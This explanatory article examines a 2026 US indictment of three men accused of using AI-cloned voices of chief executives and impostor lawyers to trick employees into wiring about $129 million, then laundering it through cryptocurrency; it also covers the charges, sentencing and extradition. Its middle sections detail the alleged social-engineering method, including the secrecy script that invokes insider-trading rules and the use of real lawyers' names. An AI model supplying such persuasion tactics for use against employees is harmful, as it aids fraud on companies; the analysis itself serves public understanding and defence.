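# The report that CEO deepfakes were used to steal $190 million

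## What does the $190 million report say, and where does the figure come from?

*CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* is a news report about a criminal case in New York. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, published it on 17 November 2026. Denham Sadler, a freelance journalist in Melbourne, wrote it. US prosecutors accuse three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, of using AI to imitate the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives and lawyers. Employees who believed the imitations allegedly sent the group about US$129 million between 2024 and 2026. The men have not stood trial, and US requests for their extradition from Europe are pending.

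Sadler's account of the case relies on a press release issued twelve days earlier, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). In it, the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor whose district includes Manhattan, announced on 5 November that the court had unsealed an indictment, making it public. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence and decide whether it is strong enough to justify charges. It is not a finding of guilt, and the grand jury does not normally hear from the defence. The $190 million is therefore the prosecution's figure, converted into Australian dollars. Sums below are in US dollars unless marked A$.

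### What kind of fraud it is

The alleged scheme is a case of CEO fraud, in which someone poses as the chief executive or another senior figure to trick an employee into sending company money. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes a simpler, unrelated case, in which the defendants allegedly phoned companies in Europe, claimed to be senior executives and told them to make large transfers.

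US authorities classify most CEO fraud as business email compromise. This category covers any fraud that redirects company payments through hacked or imitated business messages, including fake supplier invoices and fake orders from the boss. The same New York prosecutors used the term in an earlier US Department of Justice release, *Four defendants arrested multimillion dollar fraud and money laundering scheme*. In that case, the alleged conspirators emailed businesses in 2021 with fraudulent requests for money, and the victims wired more than $5.4 million to accounts the defendants controlled.

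According to prosecutors, the 2026 case stands out for its use of deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made with AI to look or sound like a real person. *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites the indictment in reporting that the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice "and sometimes the image". Much of the alleged fakery was therefore audio alone, although most people associate deepfakes with video. The group also allegedly used older methods, sending an email to make first contact and having impostor lawyers give the payment instructions.

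### From $129 million to $190 million

Sadler gave the sum as "$US129 million ($190 million)". Dividing the second number by the first yields an exchange rate of about 1.47 Australian dollars to the US dollar:

US$129 million × 1.47 ≈ A$189.6 million, or A$190 million after rounding.

The conversion is correct, but the headline uses a dollar sign without specifying Australian dollars. Australian readers would assume that currency, but anyone elsewhere who assumed US dollars would overstate the alleged theft by $61 million, or nearly half. The article's opening sentence rounds the Australian-dollar total up again, to "nearly $200 million", while the individual losses further down are in US dollars. None of the victims that prosecutors have described is Australian.

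The release itself also causes confusion because it words the amount in several ways. Its title gives $129 million, but in the first sentence prosecutors describe a scheme to defraud companies of "more than $100 million". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a detailed blog post on the release, lists two other wordings from it: "more than $129 million" for the total, and "approximately $129 million" in a quotation from the US Attorney, Jamie McDonald. The figures are compatible, since $129 million is also more than $100 million. The lower figure looks like a round minimum that a lawyer might put in a summary, though prosecutors did not explain the choice.

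Reporters then worded the total differently. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record, had "more than $100 million" in its headline. ABC News' own story, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), had "nearly $130 million". There was only one case and one total, but someone comparing headlines that month could have seen $100 million, $129 million, $130 million and $190 million and thought that there were several cases or that the losses were growing.

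How prosecutors reached that total is less clear. McDonald described it as money that the victims were deceived into sending, so it is a sum of transfers. Bot Mutiny noted that the release includes no information about whether anyone has recovered any of the money. If banks froze or returned some of it, the companies' final losses would be smaller than $129 million.

### The six losses that prosecutors itemised

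Prosecutors did not name the victim companies, but they described six of them by industry and location. ABC News, citing the indictment, reported the loss of each of the six to the dollar.

| Alleged victim | Headquarters | Alleged loss (US$) | Share of $129 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company | United Kingdom | 11,578,474 | 9.0% |
| Pet food company | Florida | 5,242,747 | 4.1% |
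| Hospital system | Missouri | 4,829,580 | 3.7% |
| Mutual fund company | Massachusetts | 4,639,918 | 3.6% |
| Hospital system | California | 2,968,497 | 2.3% |
| Bank | Rhode Island | 2,684,580 | 2.1% |
| Total of the six | | 31,943,796 | 24.8% |

The six losses come to about a quarter of the alleged total. Three of the six companies are financial firms, which together account for $18.9 million, or 59% of the itemised sum. The list is narrower than some of the coverage implies. Sadler wrote of "fintechs, hospitals and banks", but the itemised losses include one financial technology company and one bank.

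That leaves about $97 million that the release does not break down. The indictment may do so, but the news coverage does not make this clear. ABC News followed its list with "among other victims, according to the indictment", while the Associated Press, also citing court documents, described the same six companies and no others.

The coverage also mentions a company that is not in the table because it lost no money. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), written from New York for the Israeli news site Ynet, describes an employee at a large investment firm there who received a message in October 2024 that seemed to come from the chief executive. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment.

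The largest number in the coverage, thousands of companies, refers to those the group targeted, not just those that paid. According to the Associated Press, the indictment accuses the three men of targeting "thousands of companies across the world" over more than a year and a half. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* repeated the sentence. The body of *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers*, in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, also describes thousands of companies as targets, but the summary above it describes the men as "defrauding thousands of companies", apparently because an editor described attempted thefts as completed ones.

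No account gives the number of companies that lost money, but it can be estimated roughly. The six known losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost as much on average, about 18 more companies would account for the remaining $97 million, for a total of about two dozen. Prosecutors may well have picked out the larger losses, in which case the number would be higher. If no other company lost more than the Rhode Island bank, there must be at least 37 others. Still, dozens of victims is far more plausible than thousands. If 2,000 companies had lost the $97 million between them, the average loss would be less than $50,000, under a fiftieth of the smallest loss in the table. Yet the scheme, as Edelson summarised the prosecutors' case, targeted employees with authority to transfer large sums. If there were only dozens of victims, most of the companies approached did not pay.

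### Why the release has "super intelligence" in it

The prosecutors' press release of 5 November uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, and Bot Mutiny found no use of "artificial intelligence" in it. The reason is an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, that the order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, listed the kinds of text that have to switch: letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The prosecutors' release is a press statement, so it falls within that list.

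The order renamed AI to SI. Stanciuc explained that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, but Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. A week before the order, Trump argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

The new name could mislead readers here. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans at almost everything. A reader who knew that meaning but didn't know about the order could conclude from the release that the accused men had extraordinary technology. Prosecutors did not allege this or identify the tools used, and ordinary AI software can imitate a voice or a face.

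The indictment itself reportedly uses the older term. The Associated Press and ABC News both wrote "AI" or "artificial intelligence" when they summarised it. The two documents may differ because prosecutors drafted the charges while "artificial intelligence" was still the official term. Police in Spain arrested Soall on 17 June, more than three months before Trump signed the order. The order also may not cover an indictment, which is a court document, because it applies only as far as the law allows.

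The evidence for the difference is thin, though, because some reporters replaced the release's terms with their own. McDonald's statement in the release begins "SI technology offers tremendous potential". ABC News wrote "AI technology" outside the quotation marks and quoted the rest of the sentence. Greig likewise replaced "super intelligence" with "artificial intelligence" just before the quotation of McDonald's remark about impersonating real people. Journalists who made that substitution for the release could have made it for the indictment too. Sadler, by contrast, kept "super intelligence" inside the quotations and told readers about Trump's order.

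### Allegations that turned into facts

Sadler's text is mostly careful. The first sentence attributes the thefts to "US authorities", and the line under the headline refers to "alleged victims". The headline has no such qualification, and the photo caption states the accusation as fact: "Three people have used sophisticated deepfake techniques to defraud businesses of $190 million." As of that date, no court had found that the three men did so. A reader who saw only the headline and the captioned picture, as many people do on a phone or on social media, would have thought the men had been convicted, when they had only been charged.

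Other outlets also presented allegations as fact. Greig's headline calls the accused "scammers", and the article opens by saying that the Justice Department indicted them "for scamming companies". This treats the offence as established and attributes the grand jury's decision to prosecutors. Edelson told the story of the New York investment firm as fact before mentioning the indictment or using the word "allegedly". By contrast, CBS News put "allegedly" in its headline, and ABC News ended its headline with a colon and "DOJ" to show that the claim came from the Justice Department.

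The slips matter more than usual because the public record so far has only the prosecutors' account of the size of the theft, the number of victims and the part AI played. The Associated Press emailed lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit and got no immediate reply, and it could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer. According to the Free Press Journal version of the story, the court's online records still listed the case file as sealed on the evening of the announcement.

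## How did the alleged fraud work, from the first email to the laundered money?

Prosecutors allege that the group invented confidential business deals and persuaded employees to send money for these deals. A caller posing as the chief executive would bring the employee into the deal, and a caller posing as an outside lawyer would say where to send the payment. Members of the group then allegedly turned the money into cryptocurrency. ABC News, citing the indictment, dated the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026.

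Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026) quotes passages of the indictment that most news reports left out, including part of a script for the lawyer's calls. Brinsa runs a firm that advises companies on AI risk. The prosecutors' press release describes the same steps in general terms, and the US radio station WCBM reproduces much of the release's wording in its online article *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (2026).

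### The steps before the payment

The group began by choosing an employee to target. According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the targets typically worked in accounting and could approve large transfers. Greig called them "lower-level employees", while McDonald, the US Attorney, spoke of "corporate executives". A finance manager could fit both descriptions, being senior enough to approve millions but junior enough to hesitate before questioning the chief executive. A request for help with a payment would also have seemed natural to someone whose job was approving them.

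An email in the chief executive's name then introduced the deal. The group sometimes sent these messages through a platform for signing contracts online, such as DocuSign, Edelson reported. In the one email that reporters have quoted, the sender attached a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret. Companies negotiating a real acquisition use the same agreements and often the same platforms, so the paperwork helped make the deal seem real. But anyone with an account can send a document for signature, so receiving one did not prove who the sender was. An employee who signed also promised secrecy before hearing any details that might have seemed odd.

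In case the employee doubted that the chief executive had written the email, the group tried to arrange a phone or video call, in which they allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes the face. A familiar voice is harder to doubt than a name on an email, particularly when the caller already knows about the email and the deal.

During the call, the supposed chief executive would refer the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. This dealt with another worry, that only the boss had vouched for an unusual and secret payment. Brinsa pointed out that a lawyer who already knows about a deal can sound like independent confirmation. But the same group allegedly supplied both callers, so the lawyer's confirmation was not independent. Heaton (2026) went further in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, an article for a British technology consultancy, claiming that the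 purpose of the second voice was "to stop anyone checking".

The lawyer, rather than the chief executive, eventually gave the payment instruction. The strangest remaining feature was the account, which the employee did not recognise and which was often abroad. But lawyers commonly arrange payments when one company buys another, and a lawyer at an international firm has an obvious reason to name a foreign account.

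Splitting the roles this way may also have made the deception harder to detect. The person imitating the chief executive only had to introduce the deal and pass the employee on to another caller, who handled the longer conversation and the awkward questions about secrecy and bank details. The employee had probably never heard this caller's voice, so had nothing to compare it with. Prosecutors have not said that the group split the roles for this reason.

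According to the wording that WCBM reproduced, the group "typically" started with an approach that appeared to come from the chief executive and imitated the executive's "voice and/or image", so individual cases may have differed.

### The "Lawyer Call" script

Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played lawyers from the United Kingdom and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Bot Mutiny, it included language meant to convince employees not to discuss the communications with colleagues. In the passages that Brinsa quoted, the lawyer would explain that the company being acquired was publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority" for legal and regulatory reasons. The script also mentioned insider trading.

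Insider trading means buying or selling shares based on important information that the public does not have. Takeovers create an opportunity for it because a buyer usually has to offer more than the current share price. If a company's shares trade at $40 and a bidder is about to offer $52, someone who hears of the bid early can buy at $40, sell at the offer price and make 30% in a few weeks. Companies therefore restrict who knows about a bid, and a real lawyer might give an employee much the same warning.

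The scheme relied on exaggerating that warning. Rules against insider trading restrict people from trading on secret information or leaking it to others who might trade. They do not stop an employee from calling the chief executive on a number the company already holds to ask whether a deal exists, or from asking the company's own legal department whether it has heard of the outside lawyer. But to an employee who accepted the caller's version of the rules, checking with a colleague would seem like a possible offence, and paying would seem to be what both the chief executive and the law required. This argument may have worked best on the conscientious employees a company would want to approve its payments.

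The script also contained a reply for employees who asked who else knew. The lawyer would say that the chief executive, called "XYZ" in the script, had expected them to ask whether "anyone else had been NDA'd" (asked to sign a nondisclosure agreement), and that the "answer is not yet". Attributing the reply to the chief executive made the lawyer appear to be in close contact with the employee's boss. "Not yet" implied that colleagues would join the deal later, which made being the only person involved seem temporary.

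The script had a placeholder for the chief executive's name, so Soall probably intended to use it at more than one company. Prosecutors have not said how many employees heard it, or whether any of those employees worked at the six companies whose losses they itemised.

### Real lawyers' names

The group allegedly also prepared for suspicious employees who might look the lawyer up. According to Brinsa, the indictment describes the callers as usually posing as real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 biggest firms. An employee who searched for the name online would probably have found a genuine biography on the firm's website, perhaps with a photograph and a list of past deals.

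But the search could confirm only that the lawyer existed, not that the lawyer was the person on the phone. An employee could have checked that by calling the firm's switchboard and asking for the lawyer by name. An invented lawyer would have been much easier to expose, because a search would have found nothing or the firm would have had no one by that name.

Law360's headline, *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*, is slightly misleading, because prosecutors allege that many of the lawyers were real people whom the callers impersonated. It is unclear why the group favoured British lawyers. Prosecutors connect Soall with both Spain and the United Kingdom, so he may have found it easy to pose as one, but this is a guess.

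Accounts also differ on whether the group used AI to play the lawyers. Greig reported that the men used it to look and sound like the lawyers. In the release's general summary, prosecutors likewise wrote that the group used the technology to impersonate both executives and attorneys. But in their step-by-step description, they mentioned it only for the calls from the chief executive, then wrote that the group would "also impersonate those lawyers". Brinsa described someone in the operation playing the lawyer and did not mention software at that point.

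Employees might recognise their chief executive's voice from meetings or company videos, so an ordinary impostor risked sounding wrong. But they would rarely have met a particular partner at a foreign law firm, so a confident speaker with a script could have been enough to impersonate the lawyer.

### The attempt that failed and the one that succeeded

The best-documented incident is the failed attempt on the large New York investment firm, which Brinsa called an investment bank. On 8 October 2024 an employee there received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. It began, "We need to loop you into a deal we’ve been working on," according to Brinsa. Edelson's wording differed slightly but meant the same. The email came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer for the employee to ring to set up a "compliance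 call" later that day. Compliance means following laws and regulations, so the employee would have expected the call to make the deal safer.

The timetable gave the employee little time to reconsider. The email also skipped a step in the usual sequence by sending them straight to the lawyer. Neither Brinsa nor Edelson mentioned a call from the supposed chief executive in this incident, the most detailed example in the case. There may have been one, but their accounts include no cloned voice or face.

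The deception persuaded the employee to authorise a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office, which processes and records transactions after someone else has agreed to them, stopped it. The group had focused on persuading that one employee. As far as anyone has reported, the back-office staff had not received the email, signed the agreement or spoken to the lawyer.

The back office's reason for intervening is unknown. Brinsa noted that the indictment covers its role in only half a sentence and doesn't explain the decision. Staff might have followed a routine check on new recipients, noticed something odd about the account or called the real chief executive. Each possibility would suggest a different lesson for other companies.

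About a month later, prosecutors say, the Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme, roughly 6% less than the group had sought in New York. According to Brinsa, the fraud deceived the person it targeted at both banks, but it got past that person's colleagues only in Rhode Island.

The comparison is limited because no public account describes what the Rhode Island employee saw or heard, how many people had to approve the transfer, or whether anyone else at the bank questioned it. The bank may have had a second check that failed, or no second check at all. If the allegation is true, the New York attempt still shows that a company can keep its money even after the targeted employee believes everything the fraudsters say.

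The group evidently did not give up after failing in New York. If the dates are right, they used the same approach on another bank within weeks, and the scheme ran for more than a year afterwards. Each attempt took some preparation and a few calls, and could bring in millions.

### From the victims' banks to cryptocurrency

The victims paid by wire transfer, an electronic payment between bank accounts that is often hard to reverse once the recipient's bank has received it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026), a local news report on the release, listed accounts in nine countries: the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Austria, Slovakia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China.

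The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* reported that other, unidentified co-conspirators controlled the foreign accounts, so the three defendants may not have held the accounts themselves. If others did control them, the operation needed people or companies in several countries who could receive a payment of several million dollars without their banks refusing it. Prosecutors have not publicly explained how the group recruited them or whose names were on the accounts.

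Once the money arrived, the group allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency, digital money that people can hold and transfer without a bank. The members then shared it out, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors allege that the group converted the money to conceal its source, ownership and control.

Each stage would have made the money harder to recover. While it was in the first account, the victim's bank could ask the receiving bank to freeze it. That was harder if the account was in another country, with different laws and perhaps in a distant time zone. After the money was converted to cryptocurrency, the account might be empty. The holder could send the cryptocurrency to someone on another continent within minutes, with no bank between them to hold the transfer.

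Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so investigators can often follow funds from one address to the next. The record does not show who controls an address, so converting the money to cryptocurrency hid its owners more effectively than its movements. To connect an address with a person, investigators usually need other evidence, such as seized devices, messages or the customer records of a company that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

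Using nine countries created a similar obstacle for the police. To get records from a bank in Slovakia or Singapore, a US investigator usually has to ask the authorities there for help. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that Spain's National Police and Britain's National Crime Agency helped the FBI's New York office. Police arrested the three men in those two countries, though Britain is not on the list of places that received money.

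Prosecutors say Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds. Heaton reported that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. Hazan allegedly boasted that he had laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the past three years, and that he was "number one all ..." among professional money launderers. Greig combined the two claims and reported $400 million since 1994.

The alleged theft totaled $129 million, less than a third of the $400 million that Hazan boasted of laundering. If his boast was true, most of the money he laundered in those years came from elsewhere, and he was running a laundering business that served other criminals as well. But he may have been exaggerating to attract customers, and it is not clear from the published accounts when he made the claim or to whom.

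### What prosecutors have not disclosed

The public record describes the script and the bank accounts in more detail than the deepfake technology. Prosecutors have linked Soall mainly to the lawyer calls, and Hazan and Sheetrit mainly to the laundering. Neither the release nor the coverage identifies who imitated the chief executives or who operated the software. It could have been one of the three men or one of the unnamed co-conspirators.

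It is also not publicly known how many of the thefts involved an imitation during a call, how often the group showed a face, or whether video calls succeeded more often than audio ones. Prosecutors described a typical pattern, which leaves room for exceptions, and did not say which of the six itemised victims received a voice call, a video call or neither. Some employees may have paid after only an email and a conversation with the supposed lawyer, as the New York employee seems to have done in the published accounts. The Information Age headline, which attributes the full A$190 million to deepfakes of chief executives, is therefore more definite than the evidence now public.

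Prosecutors also have not explained how the group obtained the recordings that software needs to imitate each voice. Public recordings are the most likely source, especially for listed companies, because chief executives often give interviews, make speeches and speak on calls with investors. The head of a regional hospital system or a private pet food company might have left fewer public recordings, so the group could have needed another source, such as a recorded phone call or a voicemail greeting.

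Bot Mutiny noted that the release does not name the tools or describe how the imitation worked. The group could have changed a speaker's voice during the conversation, typed sentences for software to read aloud, or played clips prepared beforehand. These methods differ in how well the caller could answer an unexpected question. The indictment may not include these details either, since Brinsa quoted from it directly and named no tool.

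## What are the three men charged with, and what must be proved?

The seven charges against the men are for wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy. None of the charges depends on the software used, so prosecutors may never have to identify it. Congress created the newest of these offences in 2004, long before cheap software could imitate a chief executive on the phone.

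### The three defendants

Jacob Soall, 41, allegedly played most of the British lawyers. Sharon Hazan, 54, and Guy Sheetrit, 42, allegedly laundered the proceeds. According to the US Department of Justice, police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. The Jerusalem Post gave later dates for the two Spanish arrests, apparently by mistake.

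Hazan has a previous conviction in the same Manhattan federal court, for conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008, ABC News reported. A judge could consider it at sentencing, but jurors might never hear about it, because US courts generally bar prosecutors from using an old conviction to suggest that someone has committed a similar crime again.

The release also lists aliases for Soall and Hazan, including "Seba Clarke" and "Superman Cash", but none for Sheetrit. If those names come from online accounts, prosecutors will have to show who used the accounts.

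All three extradition requests were pending on 5 November. There are no known reports of a ruling or plea since then. The only known response from the defence is the denial by Sheetrit's lawyers.

### The seven counts

Each man faces all seven counts, according to Bot Mutiny. At trial, jurors would consider each count separately for each defendant. To convict, they would all have to agree that prosecutors had proved every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

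| Offence | Counts | What prosecutors must prove, in outline | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud conspiracy | 1 | Two or more people agreed to commit wire fraud, and the defendant knowingly joined them | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | The defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to get money or property through important lies, intended to defraud, and used an electronic communication across a state or national border, or caused someone else to | 20 years |
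| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | The defendant knowingly used a real person's identifying details without lawful authority, during and in relation to another serious crime such as wire fraud | 2 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | Two or more people agreed to launder money, and the defendant knowingly joined them | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | The defendant took part in a transaction with the proceeds of a crime such as wire fraud, knew that the money came from some serious crime, and knew that the transaction was meant to hide its source, ownership or control | 20 years |

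The last row describes the form of money laundering that best fits what prosecutors say about the cryptocurrency. US law has a separate offence of spending more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds, but its usual maximum sentence is ten years, which does not match the reported penalty.

Wire fraud does not require the victim to lose money, so the failed attempt on the New York investment firm could support the charges, like the completed thefts. An email, call or payment from one country to another easily meets the border-crossing requirement. Prosecutors may find it harder to show that every theft had enough connection with the United States. A British company suffered the largest itemised loss, and if its money went straight to another European country, the defence could argue that US law does not cover that theft.

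The alleged launderers face identity theft charges, and the man who allegedly played lawyers faces laundering charges. Under *Pinkerton v. United States*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision, a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of crimes that other members commit if those crimes were foreseeable and helped carry out the plan. If Hazan joined the fraud conspiracy, jurors could convict him of identity theft even if someone else made every call.

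The alleged launderers could therefore argue that they moved money but never joined the fraud. Jurors who believed this could still convict them on the laundering counts while acquitting them on the others, since a launderer only needs to know that the money came from some serious crime. Hazan's alleged boast of a long career in money laundering would help prosecutors on the laundering counts. But it might help Hazan on the fraud counts, because a professional launderer with many customers need not have been a partner in any one customer's scheme.

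### Convictions would not show how often the group used deepfakes

The same laws cover conduct that doesn't involve AI. Matsumoto's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), a federal judge's ruling in Brooklyn, concerns two baseball pitchers charged with wire fraud conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy, and conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery. In California, the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of four alleged members of a cybercrime group includes charges of wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft.

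An impostor could commit every offence in the table by imitating a voice without software, or by only sending emails. Jurors could therefore convict all three men without deciding whether any chief executive's voice was synthetic. Even a guilty verdict on all seven counts would not establish that deepfakes were used to steal $129 million, or how many of the thefts involved one.

Trial testimony might answer those questions. But most federal defendants plead guilty, and they can admit the elements of wire fraud without explaining which software anyone used on which call.

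### Can a voice be a "means of identification"?

The identity theft counts relate most directly to the deepfakes. Prosecutors must show that a defendant used another person's "means of identification". Federal law defines this as a name or number that can identify a specific individual, alone or together with other information. Its examples include Social Security numbers, passport numbers and unique biometric data, such as a fingerprint or a "voice print".

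A voice print is a set of measurements that a computer uses to recognise a speaker. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a cloned voice counts as one. Prosecutors could argue that cloning software has to capture the features that make a voice distinctive, and that a good enough copy might pass a bank's voice check. The defence could reply that the employee heard a similar voice, not biometric data, and that nobody would accuse a human impressionist of using a voice print.

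Prosecutors can probably avoid it. A caller who claimed to be a company's chief executive would normally have used that person's name, and a name combined with a job title and an employer identifies a specific individual. The same applies to the lawyers. The group allegedly preferred to impersonate real lawyers, which exposed the men to this charge because the law protects only real people. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must also have known that the details belonged to a real person. The published accounts do not identify the people whose details the two counts concern.

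Prosecutors must also meet the standard set in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the offence. David Dubin helped run a psychological testing company in Texas. It billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for testing a real patient, but exaggerated the qualifications of the employee who did the testing. Prosecutors said that Dubin had committed identity theft as well as healthcare fraud, because the bill included the patient's name and Medicaid number.

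All nine justices rejected that argument. Under the government's reading, almost any fraud with a customer's name on an invoice would have counted as identity theft and added two years in prison. The court held that using the identifying details must be "at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal". In a fraud case, the deception must involve the details themselves, usually by misleading someone about who is involved. Dubin had lied about how the company provided a service, not about who received it.

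CEO fraud fits the narrower rule well because the lie is about who is calling, and an employee who knew the caller's real identity would not have paid. The defence would have a stronger argument if a count concerned a real lawyer who was named in an email as an adviser on the deal but never impersonated. Even then, prosecutors could answer that the name helped persuade the employee that the deal was real.

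### Where the 104-year maximum comes from

Greig reported that the men face up to 104 years in prison. The figure is the sum of the maximum sentences for the seven counts:

(5 × 20 years) + (2 × 2 years) = 104 years

Smith (2026), in *Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme*, a post on the US law and politics blog Legal Insurrection, gave the same maximum for each type of count but did not add them up. ABC News reported "up to 20 years", which is the limit for each of the most serious counts, not for the whole case.

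A defendant would receive 104 years only if a judge imposed the maximum on every count and ordered the terms served one after another. Judges often let sentences for related crimes run at the same time. Ten years on each of the five larger counts, served at the same time, plus two years for identity theft would total 12 years.

The identity theft counts leave judges less freedom. In a release about an unrelated fraud case, the US Department of Justice described the two-year term as "mandatory" and "consecutive", meaning the judge must impose it and add it to the sentence for the underlying crime. The judge may let two such terms overlap, so these two counts would add two to four years.

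For the rest, a judge considers the federal Sentencing Guidelines and other factors set by law, as Legal Newsline noted in its coverage of another fraud case. The guidelines are advisory, but they recommend longer terms for larger losses, so the $129 million total would matter a great deal. If the recommended term exceeds the maximum for any one count, the guidelines recommend running some terms one after another, so a sentence of more than 20 years is possible.

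A San Diego case gives some sense of the possible punishment. The leader of a $27 million fraud and laundering scheme there received 151 months in prison, according to *Chinese National and Ringleader Sentenced to 12.5 Years*, a notice from the inspector general of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The alleged loss in New York is almost five times as large, which would push the recommended sentence up. But the San Diego group targeted about 2,000 elderly people, and judges can punish that more severely than stealing from companies. The New York defendants' sentences would probably also differ, depending on what each man had done and whether he had pleaded guilty.

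### What the Spanish and British courts decide

US courts do not start a trial for a serious crime without the defendant, so the case cannot go to trial until at least one of the men arrives in the US. The US has asked Spain to extradite Soall and Hazan, while Sheetrit faces extradition from London, according to Law360.

The courts in both countries will decide whether the men can be extradited, not whether they committed the fraud. Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a court in Madrid, checks that the police have the right person and that the alleged conduct would be a serious crime in both Spain and the country requesting extradition. Tricking a company into sending money is a crime in Spain with or without AI, so that condition should be easy to meet. The court also considers whether too much time has passed and whether extradition would violate the person's basic rights. It can block the extradition,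 and the Spanish government can still refuse if the court approves it.

Spain recently extradited an Algerian man to the United States to face charges of running online marketplaces for fraud tools (SC Media, *Algerian man extradited from Spain, charged with running cybercrime operation*, 2026). In another case, Spanish prosecutors opposed extraditing a businessman to Algeria (Mestre, *La Fiscalía rechaza la petición de extradición contra el hombre más buscado*, 2026). They considered several of the alleged offences too old to prosecute and saw no signs of money laundering. The alleged crimes in the deepfake case began only in 2024, so they are unlikely to be too old to prosecute.

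Mistakes in the paperwork can also disrupt an extradition. El Español's *España pone en libertad al hijo de la décima fortuna de EEUU* (2026) reports that the Audiencia Nacional released a man on 20 November because of translation errors in a US extradition request. He had to surrender his passport and remain in Spain, so the court had not rejected the request itself.

Soall may be able to fight extradition on the basis of his nationality, an argument that Hazan lacks. The Jerusalem Post described Soall as a dual Spanish and British national, and many countries are reluctant to extradite their own citizens. In 2015 the Audiencia Nacional refused to extradite a former JPMorgan trader charged by the same New York prosecutors, partly because the trader was Spanish. Even if Spain refused to extradite Soall, it might prosecute him itself, since it can try its own citizens for some crimes committed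 abroad.

In Britain, a judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court considers similar questions. The United States must provide enough information to justify an arrest, but not the evidence it would need at a trial. If much of the alleged crime happened in the United Kingdom, a defendant can also argue that a British court would be the better place to try the case. If the judge allows the extradition, the case goes to the home secretary, who can refuse only on a few narrow grounds. The defendant can appeal to the High Court.

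Extradition can take a long time. Reuters' *Cryptocurrency chief facing extradition from UK to US on fraud charges* (2026) reported that Manpreet Kohli, whom US prosecutors accuse of wire fraud and market manipulation, had lost his fight against extradition in August 2026. Prosecutors had announced the charges in October 2024, nearly two years earlier. If Sheetrit's case took as long, he could be in Britain until 2028, though he could shorten the process by agreeing to be extradited.

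The decisions abroad could also change the charges. A country can normally try an extradited person only for the offences that the sending country approved. If Spain or Britain approved only some of the seven counts against one of the men, his maximum sentence would fall below 104 years.

### Should fraud with AI carry a higher penalty?

Some US states have laws aimed at deepfake fraud. Pennsylvania, for example, made it a felony in 2025 to create or distribute a forged digital likeness in order to defraud someone. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would raise the maximum penalties for several crimes, including wire fraud and money laundering, when the offender uses AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

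Supporters of higher penalties argue that AI makes fraud more dangerous because it lets one person imitate many executives without skill at mimicry and can help a small group approach thousands of companies. A heavier penalty might deter some fraudsters, and it would let judges treat a convincing imitation as worse than an ordinary lie.

The case against an AI-specific penalty is that existing penalties are already severe. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, and the sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences for fraud that uses sophisticated methods. Someone undeterred by that probably expects not to be caught, and raising the maximum wouldn't make getting caught more likely. It is also hard to explain why stealing $5 million with a cloned voice is a worse crime than stealing the same amount with a talented impressionist. And the law would have to define AI, and prosecutors would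 have to prove that the offender used it.

A new federal penalty would almost certainly not apply to this case. The US Constitution forbids Congress from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and the alleged scheme ended in February 2026.

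## How can software imitate a person's voice or face on a live call?

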